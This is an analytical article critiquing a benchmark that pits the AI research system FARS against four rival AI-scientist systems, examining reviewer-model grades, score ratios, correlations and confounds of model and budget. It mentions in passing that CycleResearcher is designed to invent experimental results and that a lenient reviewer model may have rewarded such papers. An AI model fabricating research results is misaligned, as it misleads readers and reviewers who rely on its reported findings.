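|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v1 | A code template written by a person | Yes, up to five in a row | Machine-learning papers that extend the template |
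| The AI Scientist v2 | A broad topic | Yes, in a branching search | Machine-learning papers on open-ended topics |
| CycleResearcher | A list of references with abstracts | No, it invents the results | Machine-learning papers that score well with a reviewer model |
| Data-to-Paper | A dataset and a description of it | It analyses existing data but collects none | Statistical studies with numbers that readers can trace to the code |

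## How was the comparison run, and what were the scores?

Ravideshik and Kejriwal started with 15 proposals from FARS's public run. They chose these proposals because FARS had released repositories (online folders for a project's files) with data for them. FARS kept its repositories on GitLab, although Ravideshik and Kejriwal name GitHub, a similar site.

That reason doesn't fully explain the choice, since FARS released files for many more projects. The 15 proposals are numbered between FA0001 and FA0080, and Tang and colleagues mention eight other finished papers in the same range. Two of the eight, FA0029 and FA0064, have public code, and Analemma selected both for submission to a preprint server. Perhaps their repositories lacked suitable data. Since both were left out, Ravideshik and Kejriwal did not simply collect the papers Analemma had selected.

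The 15 papers all have low numbers, so they probably come from early in the run, which may have counted against FARS. The numbers give only a rough order in time, because FARS worked on many projects at once. Using that order, Pal and Mueller found that later papers generally got higher grades from an automated reviewer. Complaints about weak comparisons and missing detail in the methods became less common, while complaints that a study covered only one task, dataset or field became more common. It is unclear why quality would have risen, because Tang and colleagues don't describe any way for FARS to learn from its earlier papers.

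The selection seems to lean towards AI safety and security. Five of the 15 proposals concern misaligned models or attacks on models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Tang and colleagues list only 13 of FARS's 166 papers under AI safety and alignment, though they may have listed some on attacks under other topics.

This comparison relies on the titles in the benchmark's table of scores, which may not be the titles FARS gave its papers. Some are as broad as "Multimodal Vision-Language Alignment". The three titles that Tang and colleagues print are much more specific, such as "Output-Space Allocation Costs for Calibration-Guided LLM Compression", but none of those three papers is in the benchmark. The benchmark's titles are safest to read as labels for each paper's general subject.

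### From 15 proposals to 75 papers

Ravideshik and Kejriwal used wrappers, software that converts a proposal into the input each rival system expects. Those inputs differ so much that two systems could receive the same proposal in quite different forms, and a system could not follow details that its wrapper left out.

Each version of The AI Scientist wrote three papers on every proposal, or 90 in all. A language model then merged each set of three into one, leaving 30. CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper contributed 15 papers each, bringing the total to 60.

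Because of the merging step, the reviewers never saw a paper exactly as The AI Scientist had written it. Merging is not part of the system's normal method. When Yamada and colleagues had several papers on the same idea for their workshop test, they submitted the best one unedited. Merging is riskier, because three papers on one proposal may describe different experiments with different results, and the merged paper has to reconcile them. It could also help, by letting the language model drop the weakest parts. The published scores cover only the merged papers, so readers can't tell which effect was larger.

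FARS wrote nothing new for the benchmark. Its 15 papers came from the February run, so Analemma could not have adjusted the system to suit the test. The rivals had the following costs and running times per paper:

| System | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v1 | 72 | $16 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 88 | $26 |
| CycleResearcher | 10 | $17 |
| Data-to-Paper | 20 | $9 |

At these prices, the 60 papers cost about $1,020, slightly less than the average cost of a single FARS paper. If the figures for The AI Scientist are for each of the three papers before merging, the total was about $2,280.

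### How the reviewers graded the papers

Three language models each reviewed all 75 papers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They graded each paper from 1 to 5 on originality, rigour, clarity and significance, and gave it an overall grade. This produced 225 overall grades.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal also report a synthesis score, which combines the three reviewers' grades. For all 75 papers, the overall synthesis score equals the median of the three grades. For example, one FARS paper received 2 from GPT-5.4, 4 from Gemini and 2 from Claude, and its synthesis score is 2, although the average is 2.67.

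Using the median keeps one unusual reviewer from skewing the result. It also means that when two reviewers give a paper the same grade, the third can't change the median. Gemini and Claude gave the same overall grade to 68 of the 75 papers, so GPT-5.4 could affect the synthesis score of only the other seven, six by FARS and one by Data-to-Paper.

The methods section of the benchmark paper describes a second set of four grading dimensions. The published breakdown covers only originality, rigour, clarity and significance, so the second set does not appear in the results.

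### The scores

FARS had the highest average from every reviewer:

| System | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 2.14 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.27 |
| CycleResearcher | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data-to-Paper | 1.87 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An average of exactly 1.00 means every paper got the lowest possible grade. Claude gave a 1 to all 60 rival papers, and Gemini gave a 1 to all but one of them.

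The benchmark paper's abstract gives 1.87 as the highest average for any rival, but CycleResearcher averaged 2.00 with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer. The abstract therefore overstates FARS's lead with that reviewer.

The other problem is FARS's average grade from GPT-5.4, which is given as 2.14. The 15 individual grades add up to 33, so the average should be 2.20. Leaving out one paper with a grade of 3 would produce 2.14, so a missing grade may explain the error, which slightly understates FARS's result. The other three FARS averages match the individual grades. CycleResearcher got 30 points from GPT-5.4, compared with FARS's 33.

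The next table has the overall grades for each FARS paper, with the benchmark's labels for the proposals.

| Proposal | Label | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA0001 | Canary Control for Emergent Misalignment | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| FA0005 | Mechanistic Interpretability via Sparse Autoencoders | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| FA0006 | Web-Agent Evaluation with Evidence-Based Judging | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
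| FA0007 | Subsegment Scanning for Padding Attacks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| FA0013 | Recurrent VLA Policy Stability Analysis | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FA0015 | Reward Model Overoptimization in Jailbreaks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FA0020 | Code Execution Verification for Hallucination Reduction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FA0021 | Concept Drift in Domain-Transfer Fine-tuning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FA0035 | Uncertainty Calibration via Ensemble Disagreement | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
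| FA0042 | Trojan Detection via Unlearning Analysis | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| FA0046 | Watermark Detection for Copyright Attribution | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FA0063 | Adversarial Robustness via Curriculum Training | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| FA0067 | Bias Mitigation via Paraphrased Data Augmentation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FA0077 | Multimodal Vision-Language Alignment | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| FA0080 | Faithfulness of Attention-Based Explanations | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

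Most of these grades are low. Of the 45, 28 are 2s and 14 are 3s. Gemini gave the only two 4s, and no FARS paper got a 5. The grades differed most for FA0035 and FA0080. Gemini rated FA0035 good, while the other two reviewers rated it poor. Gemini gave FA0080 the lowest possible grade, while Claude gave it a 3.

FARS's lead was consistent, though. It had the higher synthesis score in 59 of 60 comparisons, one for each rival on each proposal. The exception was FA0013, a proposal on models that control robots using images and instructions, where FARS and Data-to-Paper both scored 2.

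GPT-5.4's grades differed much less between the systems. It gave FARS and Data-to-Paper the same grade on 11 of the 15 proposals, and FARS and The AI Scientist v1 the same grade on 10. It never graded either rival above FARS, so FARS still ranked first.

FARS did best on clarity, where its synthesis scores averaged 2.87 out of 5. It averaged 2.00 for each of originality, rigour and significance. CycleResearcher had the best clarity score among the rivals, at 1.60, which was 1.27 points behind FARS. In the other three dimensions, FARS could not lead by more than one point because the lowest possible score is 1. Ravideshik and Kejriwal write that FARS "excels across all four dimensions", which overstates an average of 2 out of 5 in three of them.

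They also conclude that the faster and cheaper systems, Data-to-Paper and CycleResearcher, produce worse papers. That may be true compared with FARS, but not with the other rivals. The AI Scientist v2 was the slowest and most expensive of the four and had the lowest average score from GPT-5.4. Data-to-Paper was the cheapest and had the highest synthesis score of the four, although its lead comes from a single paper.

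### Proposal FA0006: judging web agents

Ravideshik and Kejriwal examine in detail a proposal to judge web agents twice, with and without their reasoning. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning that it has booked a flight, but the last page it visited shows an error message. A judge that reads the reasoning may accept this claim, while the same judge is more likely to notice the error when it sees only the evidence. If the two verdicts differ, the case goes to a stricter check, in which the judge must base its decision on specific evidence. This way, people don't have to check every run.

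The stricter check is used only when the judge's two verdicts disagree, which keeps the cost down. If the judge makes the same mistake both times, the case never reaches that check. This can happen when, for instance, the record doesn't include the error message.

FARS turned the idea into a procedure other researchers could follow, and tested it on a sample of runs. The reviewers called the method "simple, intuitive, and clearly presented". GPT-5.4 and Claude gave the paper 3, and Gemini gave it 4. Its synthesis score for clarity was also 3, while the rivals scored between 1 and 2. In their discussion of the case, Ravideshik and Kejriwal don't give the sample size or FARS's results, so readers can't tell whether the method made the judge more accurate.

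All four rivals had an overall synthesis score of 1 on this proposal. The reviewers found different faults in their papers:

- **CycleResearcher** correctly identified the problem, that an agent's reasoning can mislead a judge. But the reviewers criticised its "undeveloped methodology", because the paper did not explain how to carry out the two judgements or how to test whether they helped.
- **Data-to-Paper** misdescribed existing tests of web agents and failed to connect its method to the problem of judging them. The reviewers rejected the paper for "major conceptual, scholarly, and technical flaws".
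- **The AI Scientist v1 and v2** both left the main idea too vague to put into practice. Their papers lacked experimental details, statistical checks and a clear description of the algorithm.

Some of these failures are unsurprising, because Data-to-Paper's developers designed it for statistical studies of existing data, and CycleResearcher normally invents its results. More surprisingly, many of the papers were vague about the method, even though the proposal described the two judgements and the stricter check. Either the wrappers lost those details or the systems failed to use them, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal don't establish which. For The AI Scientist, the merging step could also have removed them.

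FA0006 was FARS's best result in the benchmark, although Ravideshik and Kejriwal call it a "representative" proposal. Its three grades add up to 10, the highest total of any FARS paper, and it received one of the only two 4s. A typical FARS paper got a 2 from each reviewer. In the synthesis scores, FARS got a 3 and every rival a 1 on only four proposals, including FA0006. On ten others, FARS got a 2 and every rival a 1, and on FA0013 FARS tied with Data-to-Paper.

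They also argue from this case, without support from the grades, that reviewers agree more closely about FARS papers than about the rivals' papers. The three reviewers' grades differed by one point on the FARS paper and by no more than that on any other. All three agreed only on Data-to-Paper's paper, which they each gave a 1.

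## Does "twice as good" follow from the scores?

No. The scores put FARS first, but the "twice" depends on the number at which the scale starts. Ravideshik and Kejriwal numbered their five grades from 1 to 5. Suppose they had numbered the same grades from 0 to 4. Every reviewer would still have the same opinion of every paper, but the ratios between the averages would be very different:

| Reviewer | FARS average (1 to 5) | Next-best rival (1 to 5) | Ratio | Ratio on a 0 to 4 scale |
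|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.20 | 2.00 (CycleResearcher) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.47 | 1.07 (Data-to-Paper) | 2.3 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.47 | 1.00 (all four) | 2.5 | undefined |
| Synthesis | 2.27 | 1.07 (Data-to-Paper) | 2.1 | 19 |

If the grades were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, FARS's average score from Gemini would go from 2.3 times Data-to-Paper's to 22 times. Claude's grades would give no ratio, because every rival would average 0. If the grades were numbered from 2 to 6, the ratios from both models' grades would fall to about 1.7, and FARS would no longer score more than twice as high as its rivals.

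If FARS averages *F* and a rival averages *R*, adding a constant *c* to every grade changes the ratio from *F*/*R* to (*F* + *c*)/(*R* + *c*). A ratio is meaningful only on a scale where zero means "none", as it does for weight or length. A 10-kilogram box is twice as heavy as a 5-kilogram box in any unit, but 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Grades are like temperatures because a 1 does not stand for one unit of quality.

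The problem is worse because the rivals are at the bottom of the scale. When a rival averages exactly 1, the lowest grade, the ratio equals FARS's own average. Any system that averaged 2 would then count as "twice as good", although 2 is only one step above the lowest grade. Going from 4 to 5 is also one step, but it raises the score by only a quarter. Ravideshik and Kejriwal use the same arithmetic for proposal FA0006, calling a 3 against a 1 a "three-fold advantage".

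The floor could also hide part of FARS's lead, because a weak but honest study and a paper with no usable content would both get a 1. If lower grades had been available, the reviewers might have scored some rivals much lower.

It makes more sense to measure the lead in grades, because the difference *F* − *R* stays the same wherever the numbering starts. FARS led the next-best rival by 1.47 grades with Claude, 1.40 with Gemini and 0.20 with GPT-5.4. This still assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 2 to 3, and nobody has shown that the reviewers used the scale that way.

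### The ranking

The order of the systems does not depend on the numbering. For example, GPT-5.4 gave three FARS papers a 3 and the other twelve a 2, and gave every CycleResearcher paper a 2, so FARS comes out ahead under any numbering that puts a 3 above a 2. The same is true of its lead over every other rival, with all three reviewers.

The next table also compares FARS with the best rival on each proposal. This test is demanding because FARS has to beat the highest of four grades.

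| Reviewer | Ranking | FARS wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | FARS, CycleResearcher, Data-to-Paper and The AI Scientist v1 (tied), The AI Scientist v2 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini | FARS, Data-to-Paper, the other three (tied) | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude | FARS, all four rivals (tied) | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's two ties were on FA0013, where Data-to-Paper also got a 2, and FA0080, where every system got a 1.

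A sign test gives a rough idea of whether chance could explain these results. It ignores ties and calculates how often all the remaining comparisons would favour the same side if each were a coin toss. That would happen once in 16,384 tries for Claude's 15 wins, once in 4,096 for Gemini's 13, and once in four for GPT-5.4's three. GPT-5.4's grades are therefore weak evidence that FARS was better than the best rival. The evidence from its grades is a little stronger when FARS is compared with one rival at a time. FARS beat The AI Scientist v2 on seven proposals and tied on eight, which would happen by chance about once in 64 tries.

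Ravideshik and Kejriwal write that FARS "significantly" outperforms the others and that they ran statistical tests comparing pairs of systems. However, they publish no results from those tests, and their only p-values are for the agreement between reviewers. They also say that FARS led with "all four reviewer models", but they used three, and the fourth is the synthesis score.

### Gaps in the published table

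Missing grades complicate any check of the agreement between reviewers. Seven of CycleResearcher's 15 cells are blank, including the one for FA0006. The other eight all contain a 2 from GPT-5.4 and a 1 each from Gemini and Claude, and the printed averages are also 2, 1 and 1. If those averages cover all 15 papers, every missing Gemini and Claude grade must be a 1, because 1 is the lowest grade.

The published correlation supports this reading. Ravideshik and Kejriwal report a correlation of 0.907 between Gemini and Claude. Filling the blanks with 1s gives the same figure, while leaving out those seven papers gives 0.903. The calculations here therefore use the filled-in table.

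The correlations also suggest that GPT-5.4's printed average for FARS is 2.14 instead of 2.20 because a grade of 3 was left out. The preprint gives GPT-5.4's correlation as 0.318 with Gemini and 0.315 with Claude, but the full table gives 0.37 for both. Leaving out GPT-5.4's grade for either FA0007 or FA0042 reproduces both printed correlations.

The missing 3 and the abstract's wrong average for the best rival have little effect on the main result. FARS scored 1.14 times as high as the next-best system with GPT-5.4 according to the abstract's figures, and 1.10 times as high according to the corrected ones.

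### What a correlation of 0.907 means

Ravideshik and Kejriwal argue that the agreement between Gemini and Claude validates their method and reflects "genuine quality signals rather than arbitrary noise". They measure this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1, when two reviewers rank the papers in opposite orders, to 1, when they rank them in the same order. A value near 0 means one reviewer's ranking doesn't help predict the other's.

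The calculation replaces each grade with a rank. Papers with the same grade each get the average of the ranks they occupy. For instance, Gemini gave 60 papers a 1, so each gets the average of ranks 1 to 60, which is 30.5.

| Grade | Papers, Gemini | Shared rank | Papers, Claude | Shared rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30.5 | 60 | 30.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 65 | 8 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 71.5 | 7 | 72 |
| 4 | 2 | 74.5 | 0 | – |

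If a paper has rank *g* from Gemini and *k* from Claude, and the average rank is 38, the correlation is

*ρ* = Σ(*g* − 38)(*k* − 38) / √[Σ(*g* − 38)² × Σ(*k* − 38)²]

Over all 75 papers, this comes to 15,503 / 17,087 = 0.907, as published.

Among the 75 papers, almost every FARS paper got at least a 2 from both reviewers, and almost every rival paper got a 1 from both. Pooling two such different groups can produce a high correlation between the reviewers' scores even if those scores are unrelated within each group. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists this among the causes of spurious correlations.

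Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, gives an example with two groups of 100 observations. The correlation was 0.08 in one group and 0.01 in the other, but 0.76 when Saccenti combined them, only because one group had higher averages on both measurements. Saccenti also gives a formula that separates the two sources of a correlation. Applied to the ranks here, it splits the top of the fraction into three parts:

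- **Differences among the rivals** contribute 0, because Claude gave all of them the same grade.
- **Differences among the FARS papers** contribute −78.
- **The difference between FARS and the rivals** contributes 15,581. FARS papers had an average rank of 65.7 from Gemini and 68.0 from Claude, compared with 31.1 and 30.5 for the rivals. Multiplying the two gaps by 15 × 60 / 75 gives this figure.

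The third part alone would give a correlation of 0.912, so the difference between the two groups accounts for all the agreement. The reviewers' opinions of individual FARS papers lower the correlation slightly. If someone shuffled Gemini's 15 FARS grades among the 15 papers, the overall correlation would still average 0.912.

Checking whether Gemini and Claude give higher grades to the same FARS papers requires looking at those papers alone. The table shows how many of them received each pair of grades.

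| | Claude: 2 | Claude: 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini: 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini: 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini: 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini: 4 | 1 | 1 |

When these 15 papers are ranked on their own, the average rank is 8 instead of 38, and the same formula gives 37.5 / √(232.5 × 210) = 0.17, which is close to no agreement on the order. One of the two papers that Gemini scored highest got a 2 from Claude, and the paper that Gemini scored lowest got a 3.

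The 0.17 is uncertain. With only 15 papers, a standard approximation puts the plausible range at roughly −0.4 to 0.6, and leaving out FA0080 raises the figure to 0.36. The grades also fall within a narrow range, and *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, notes that a restricted range lowers a correlation even when the raters agree closely. Gemini and Claude gave nine of the 15 papers the same grade, while chance would produce about six matches. They may well agree a little about FARS papers, but there is too little data to be sure.

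The 0.907 therefore supports a narrower claim than the preprint's, namely that two reviewers separately found FARS papers better than the rivals' papers. It does not show that their grades can be used to tell which of two FARS papers is better. Ravideshik and Kejriwal hope that developers will use such grades to improve AI scientists step by step, and the smaller differences matter most for that purpose.

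They also cite a correlation of 0.961 between the synthesis score and both Gemini and Claude. This adds very little, because for the 68 papers on which Gemini and Claude agreed, the synthesis score is the grade they both gave.

Even close agreement would not prove that the reviewers were right, because they might make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT, Claude and Grok models to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases with a known solution. Each model was right more than 90 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

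*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three such judges therefore give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, since their errors were about as similar as those of three Gemini models. The figure may be different for the benchmark, because its reviewers were older models and grading a paper is much harder than the task in this test.

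### Is GPT-5.4 the better or the worse judge?

Ravideshik and Kejriwal infer that GPT-5.4 used "substantially different criteria" because its published correlations with the other reviewers are low, about 0.32. The grades don't support that conclusion. GPT-5.4 gave 63 of the 75 papers a 2, and so many ties limit how high a correlation can be. Given how many papers each reviewer placed at each grade, the highest possible correlation was 0.38 with Gemini and 0.37 with Claude. The full table gives 0.37 for both, so GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude as closely as its grades allowed. The two never ranked a pair of papers in opposite orders.

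Among the FARS papers, GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with Gemini's and 0.53 with Claude's, far above the 0.17 between Gemini's and Claude's. GPT-5.4's correlations depend on just three papers that it gave a 3, but they give little reason to think it was the outlier.

GPT-5.4 and Claude differed mainly in how severely they graded the rivals. GPT-5.4 gave 51 of their 60 papers a 2, while Claude gave all 60 a 1. A correlation can't show which of them was too strict or too lenient. *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, explains that a judge's scores can correlate highly with human graders' scores even if the judge is always too strict by the same amount.

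GPT-5.4 may have been the worse judge. It gave 84 percent of papers the same grade, so its grades do little to separate good papers from bad ones. CycleResearcher was also the only rival to get no 1s from GPT-5.4, even though its developers designed it to invent experimental results. If it did so here, GPT-5.4 may have rewarded papers for looking complete.

A judge that disagrees with the others can be a poor one. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine AI systems. The two best judges ranked only two of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the human votes, while the worst reversed 15.

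GPT-5.4 was the only reviewer whose scores differed much between the rivals. The human experts in the CycleResearcher study also saw a difference, preferring CycleResearcher's papers to The AI Scientist's. They rated neither system near the bottom of the scale, but they saw only selected CycleResearcher papers.

There is also some evidence that lenient automated reviewers score papers too highly. Tang and colleagues report that human reviewers gave FARS papers an average of 3.23 out of 10, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public automated reviewer, gave them 5.00. This is not clear evidence against GPT-5.4's scores, because GPT-5.4 was lenient only towards the rivals and gave FARS a lower average than Gemini or Claude did. Human grades for the 60 rival papers would be a better test, but the benchmark has none.

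## Was the contest even?

FARS and its rivals differed in much more than design. The rivals used an older language model, spent a small fraction as much money, and worked on research questions that FARS had picked for itself. Most of these differences favoured FARS, though one or two may have helped the rivals.

### The underlying model

Ravideshik and Kejriwal list GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, as the model behind all four rivals. Analemma has not named FARS's underlying models, but FARS began its run in February 2026 and drew its diagrams with a Google model from November 2025. Analemma seems unlikely to have paired that model with a language model as old as GPT-4o.

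GPT-4o was also weaker than the models Clune and his co-authors normally use to generate The AI Scientist v2's ideas and write its code. CycleResearcher may have been at an even greater disadvantage. If GPT-4o wrote its papers, the benchmark tested the procedure without the training that Weng and colleagues used to raise its grades.

The best evidence on how much the model matters comes from The AI Scientist. Clune and his co-authors ran the system with models released up to June 2025, and their automated reviewer graded the papers from 1 to 10. Newer models produced better papers. A model's release date accounted for about half the variation in scores (R² = 0.517), and the trend is very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.00001). With recent models, the average paper came close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

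Sakana AI calls this a "clear scaling law". That is generous for a trend in one system over about two years, with only three or six papers behind each point. Lu and colleagues treat release date as a good proxy for capability, but it is a rough one. Llama-3.1 405B came out two months after GPT-4o and did far worse in version 1 of the system:

| Underlying model | Diffusion template | Language template | Grokking template |
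|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 2.61 | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

These are average scores from the same automated reviewer. The design was the same in every row, but changing the model moved the average by as much as 2.3 points. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, both from 2024, was 0.16 to 0.73 points. These points can't be reliably converted into the August benchmark's five grades, so they show the direction of the newer model's effect but not its size in those grades.

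The design of the software around a model can also make a large difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a software-repair test on which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of the tasks with a basic set-up and 62.2 percent with a better one. FARS's design could therefore account for much of its lead, even if its model helped.

The two effects also interact. *YouRA* (2026) compares an AI scientist of that name with The AI Scientist v2 on the same underlying models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, removing any one of four components from YouRA left it below The AI Scientist v2, but with Sonnet 4.6, all four reduced versions stayed above The AI Scientist v2. Which of two designs wins can depend on the model they share, so even a fair test on GPT-4o might not predict the result on a newer model.

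### Money

FARS spent about $1,120 on each paper. The next table sets this against the rivals' costs in the benchmark.

| System | Minutes per paper | Papers per day | Cost per paper | FARS's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v1 | 72 | 20 | $16 | 70 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 88 | 16 | $26 | 43 |
| CycleResearcher | 10 | 144 | $17 | 66 |
| Data-to-Paper | 20 | 72 | $9 | 124 |

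The spending multiples are rough. If the figures for The AI Scientist cover only one of the three papers that went into each merged paper, FARS spent 23 times as much as version 1 and 14 times as much as version 2. FARS's figure also includes GPU fees, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal do not say whether the rivals' figures do. The gap is still far too large for differences in accounting to explain.

The running times also suggest that version 2 ran under tighter limits than usual. A complete run normally takes between several hours and 15 hours. For the workshop test, Clune and his co-authors allowed up to 57 nodes per search and up to an hour for each node's experiment, and they ran several nodes at once. An 88-minute run probably involved a smaller search or very quick experiments. Ravideshik and Kejriwal do not report the number of nodes.

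More computing seems to improve the papers. Clune and his co-authors ran version 2 on Claude Sonnet 4 with 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes in the last two stages of the search, and the automated reviewer's scores generally rose with the number of nodes. But their graph covers only scores from 3.2 to 4.0, so using eight times as many nodes raised the score by less than one point out of ten.

The result is also less certain than it looks. The 30 grades averaged in each point on the graph come from five reviews of each of six papers, and those papers came from only three ideas. The smaller searches also reused the first few nodes of the larger one. This is decent evidence that extra computing helps, but we can't infer much from it about what a fortyfold increase would do, especially with GPT-4o.

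*Scientist World* (2026) gives a reason not to put too much weight on money. It tested AI scientists on ten research tasks with the same computing budget for each attempt, and the leading models did not win simply by using more of it. Their results had a correlation of 0.89 with separate ratings of the quality of their research.

Some of the rivals could not have used $1,120 on a paper. The AI Scientist v1 runs at most five experiments of up to two hours each, and Data-to-Paper follows a fixed series of steps. FARS deserves some credit for a design that can use a large budget. The AI Scientist v2 could also use a larger budget, because its users can allow a larger search.

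### FARS's own questions

FARS wrote the 15 proposals to fit its own computing budget, and Tang and colleagues report that its experiments could run for days. Experiments practical for FARS may have been impossible for The AI Scientist v2, which stops each one after an hour. It is unclear how many of the 15 proposals posed this problem.

FARS had also already finished a paper on every proposal in the benchmark. Some of its other proposals probably never produced a paper, but the benchmark could not include these, because Ravideshik and Kejriwal needed proposals with published data and a FARS paper for comparison. Using only proposals that FARS had managed to complete clearly favoured it, although the published scores are not enough to estimate by how much.

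On the other hand, the proposals from FARS gave its rivals a better start than they usually have. Each included a hypothesis, a survey of related work and a plan for the experiments. The AI Scientist often produces undeveloped ideas, and here FARS had already developed the ideas. The benefit may have been small, because Ravideshik and Kejriwal had both versions of The AI Scientist generate three ideas from each proposal, and these could depart from the original plan.

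Data-to-Paper had a more basic problem. It received datasets from FARS's repositories instead of the proposals, so it was not really working on the same task. Its paper on FA0006 discussed web agents, so it must have learned something about the topic, but if it never saw the proposal, it is hardly surprising that the paper didn't address the problem of judging them. Ready-made data may have spared it some work, but its low scores are weak evidence of how well it does the job its developers designed it for.

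The merging step may have hurt The AI Scientist, whose developers choose among drafts rather than merging them. For the paper that passed workshop review, Clune and his co-authors made eight attempts at the experiments, produced 24 write-ups, and submitted one. In the benchmark, GPT-5.4 graded the merged papers slightly lower on average than those of the other two rivals. Gemini and Claude gave all four rivals scores at or near the minimum, so any damage from merging would not show in those scores.

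### Repeat runs, blinding and newer rivals

Ravideshik and Kejriwal report no repeat runs. Each version of The AI Scientist wrote three papers per proposal, but each paper came from a different idea, so they do not show how much the result would vary if the system tried the same idea again. This matters because research depends partly on luck. But the lack of repeat runs favours neither side, and luck is unlikely to explain a lead as consistent as FARS's.

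Ravideshik and Kejriwal also leave out failed attempts. In the tests by Clune and his co-authors, The AI Scientist v1 with GPT-4o turned 154 ideas into 43 papers. It had dropped some of the ideas as unoriginal, but GPT-4o also often failed to produce a working document. In the benchmark, the same combination produced all 45 required papers. Ravideshik and Kejriwal may have restarted failed runs or fixed the problem in their wrapper, but they mention neither. If they did restart runs, the rivals' scores would overstate the systems' typical performance.

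The benchmark paper does not describe any blinding of the reviewers, such as removing system names and putting the papers into a common format. Sakana AI says that it watermarks all of its papers as AI-generated, and a language model might grade a paper differently if it detected the mark. It is unknown whether the marks survived the merging, or whether any bias helped or hurt Sakana's scores.

The benchmark includes no rival that appeared after April 2025, so FARS's lead over these four doesn't show how it would do against systems as new as it is.

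### The case for the benchmark

Comparing whole products makes sense for someone choosing an AI scientist, who cares about the finished papers and may not mind whether they are good because of the design, the model or the computing budget. All five systems also worked on the same 15 subjects, which is better than comparing papers that each developer chose to release.

But a buyer in August 2026 would have little reason to run the rivals on GPT-4o. The code for both versions of The AI Scientist is public, and its users can choose a newer model. They could also make 43 attempts with version 2 for the price of one FARS paper and keep the best. Picking the best might improve quality less than expected, since CycleResearcher's automated reviewer rated its best-of-100 papers much more highly than human experts did. A comparison for buyers should still give each product a sensible configuration,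 and ideally the same budget.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal can also reply that they never presented FARS as an ordinary contestant. They call it a "reference standard", leave it out of their cost table and state that its costs are not directly comparable. This is a fair defence of the table, but not of their conclusion that FARS "significantly outperforms all competing frameworks" or their claim that its lead reflects systematic differences in the ability to generate research. They also wrongly describe the set-up as a "controlled comparison".

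A comparison by FARS's own developers provides better support for it. Tang and colleagues used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer to score both FARS papers and published papers by other systems. The FARS papers averaged 5.00 out of 10, compared with 2.29 for 71 papers by The AI Scientist v1, 2.40 for three by version 2, and 2.78 for six by CycleResearcher.

This comparison avoids several of the August benchmark's problems. The rivals were not working from FARS's proposals, nobody had merged their papers, and version 1 wrote its papers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its best model at the time. The developers had also chosen which papers to release, which should have helped the rivals. FARS still led by more than two points. The proposals and the merging therefore probably did not create its lead in August, but newer models and more money could still explain it. Tang and colleagues themselves say that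 the comparison is not a controlled benchmark.

### How to separate design from resources

Let *S*(design, model, budget) be the average grade for a design running on a given model with a given budget. The benchmark measured FARS's lead over The AI Scientist v2 as

*S*(FARS, new model, $1,120) − *S*(v2, GPT-4o, $26)

Here "new model" means whatever FARS used. The lead is the sum of three differences:

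| Source of the lead | Difference |
|---|---|
| Design | *S*(FARS, new model, $1,120) − *S*(v2, new model, $1,120) |
| Model | *S*(v2, new model, $1,120) − *S*(v2, GPT-4o, $1,120) |
| Money | *S*(v2, GPT-4o, $1,120) − *S*(v2, GPT-4o, $26) |

The total for the synthesis score was 1.27 grades. Nobody has measured the three parts, because nobody has run version 2 on FARS's model or with FARS's budget. The size of each part would also depend on which change was made first, since extra money may raise the score more with a better model.

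A fairer test would give every system the same model and the same budget. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared versions of an AI agent for a biology problem under strict controls, with a plan made public before the experiments began. Every version used the same model, the same 15 test cases and the same number of attempts, and only the instructions changed. Most of the parts meant to make the agent follow the scientific method were not worth including. A complicated design like FARS's may also contain parts that contribute little.

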